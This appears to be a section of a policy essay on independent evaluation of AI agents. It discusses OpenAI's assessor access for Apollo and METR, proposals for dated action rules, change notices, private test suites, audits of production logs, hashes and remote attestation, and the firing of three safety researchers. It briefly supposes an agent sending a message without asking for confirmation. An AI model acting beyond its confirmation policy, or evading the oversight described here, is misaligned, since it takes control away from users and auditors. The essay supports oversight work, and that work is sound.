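In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of that pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and that OpenAI acknowledged METR's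 assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Some limits are reasonable, since an assessor with unrestricted access could leak customers' data or a model. But assessors should publish what they requested and what OpenAI refused, so that readers can tell whether the assessors found no problems or couldn't check.

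### Making disclosures checkable

Outsiders would need less inside access if companies published their rules in a form that people could test. They could start by dating each version of an agent's action rules and keeping the old versions public. If an agent then sent a message without asking, a user could check whether that day's rules allowed it. Anthropic already publishes dated system prompts for its Claude chat product, and OpenAI keeps a changelog for its Model Spec. Neither covers the confirmation policy for dots.

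With change notices, testers would know when to repeat their tests. Companies already issue some notices, though they choose which changes to mention. OpenAI included a change log in its system card for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic announced the new Auto mode default for Claude Code a week in advance.

Independent organisations can also write and run their own tests. METR used its own software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the UK AI Security Institute used its own hacking exercises on GPT-6 Astra. Those tests measured ability or misconduct, but the same arrangement would work for testing how agents handle approvals. Keeping the tasks private would stop a company from training its agent on them. The testers would need thousands of varied cases to support a claim of a low failure rate, and the company would have to let them test the configuration that customers use.

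AI companies already share some information confidentially with researchers and regulators. METR has received non-public information from OpenAI, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send system prompts to the AI Office. An auditor with a confirmation policy and a sample of production logs could check how often the agent followed the policy, without publishing either. The sample should include actions that the company did not classify as sensitive, because it may have misclassified some of them. The public would still have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would need to be free to report a bad result. Illinois will require yearly audits, which could use this method if they cover approvals.

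None of this proves which version of the rules was running when a particular customer's agent acted. Cryptography could help. For example, a company could publish a hash of its policy, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The company would add random data to the text before calculating the hash, so that nobody could confirm a guess at the wording. If it later showed an auditor the policy and the random data, the auditor could recalculate the hash and confirm that this was the text the company had committed to.

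A hash doesn't prove that the company used the text. To prove that, the server's hardware would have to measure the software and policy it loaded and sign the result, a technique called remote attestation. The agent could attach the signed result to its record of a payment, and the customer or auditor could compare it with the published hash. They would have to trust the hardware maker, and any part of the system outside the measurement could still change without being detected. A valid signature also wouldn't show that the rules were good or that the model followed them.

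ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, but the signatures identified only the sender, not the confirmation policy in force. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic disclosures described so far includes proof of the agent's configuration. Dated rules and change notices would be far easier to introduce than such proof, and an auditor would need them anyway to interpret a signature.

### Employees as a source

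Employees may know about failures that aren't in any document an auditor requests. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about contact with outside evaluators.

According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. RTTNews' *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that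 Korbak also says he had repeatedly warned about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces in full a note from OpenAI's research leaders, who say the breach went beyond what the letter describes. They deny that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and say OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also say the company encourages internal criticism and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

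The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not identified the information involved. Withholding it may be necessary to protect it, but this prevents outsiders from checking the accusation. The researchers can describe what they did, but not everything the investigation considered. They may also have broken a rule while doing work they believed was part of their jobs.

The dispute could affect later investigations whichever account is correct. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably tell assessors less, and METR's work at OpenAI depended partly on people answering questions freely.

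Written rules on what employees may tell assessors would help. Under the November programme, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo, which at least gives them clear permission. Apollo can ask to speak with others. But if an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to an NPR story reproduced in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing would have to find another route.
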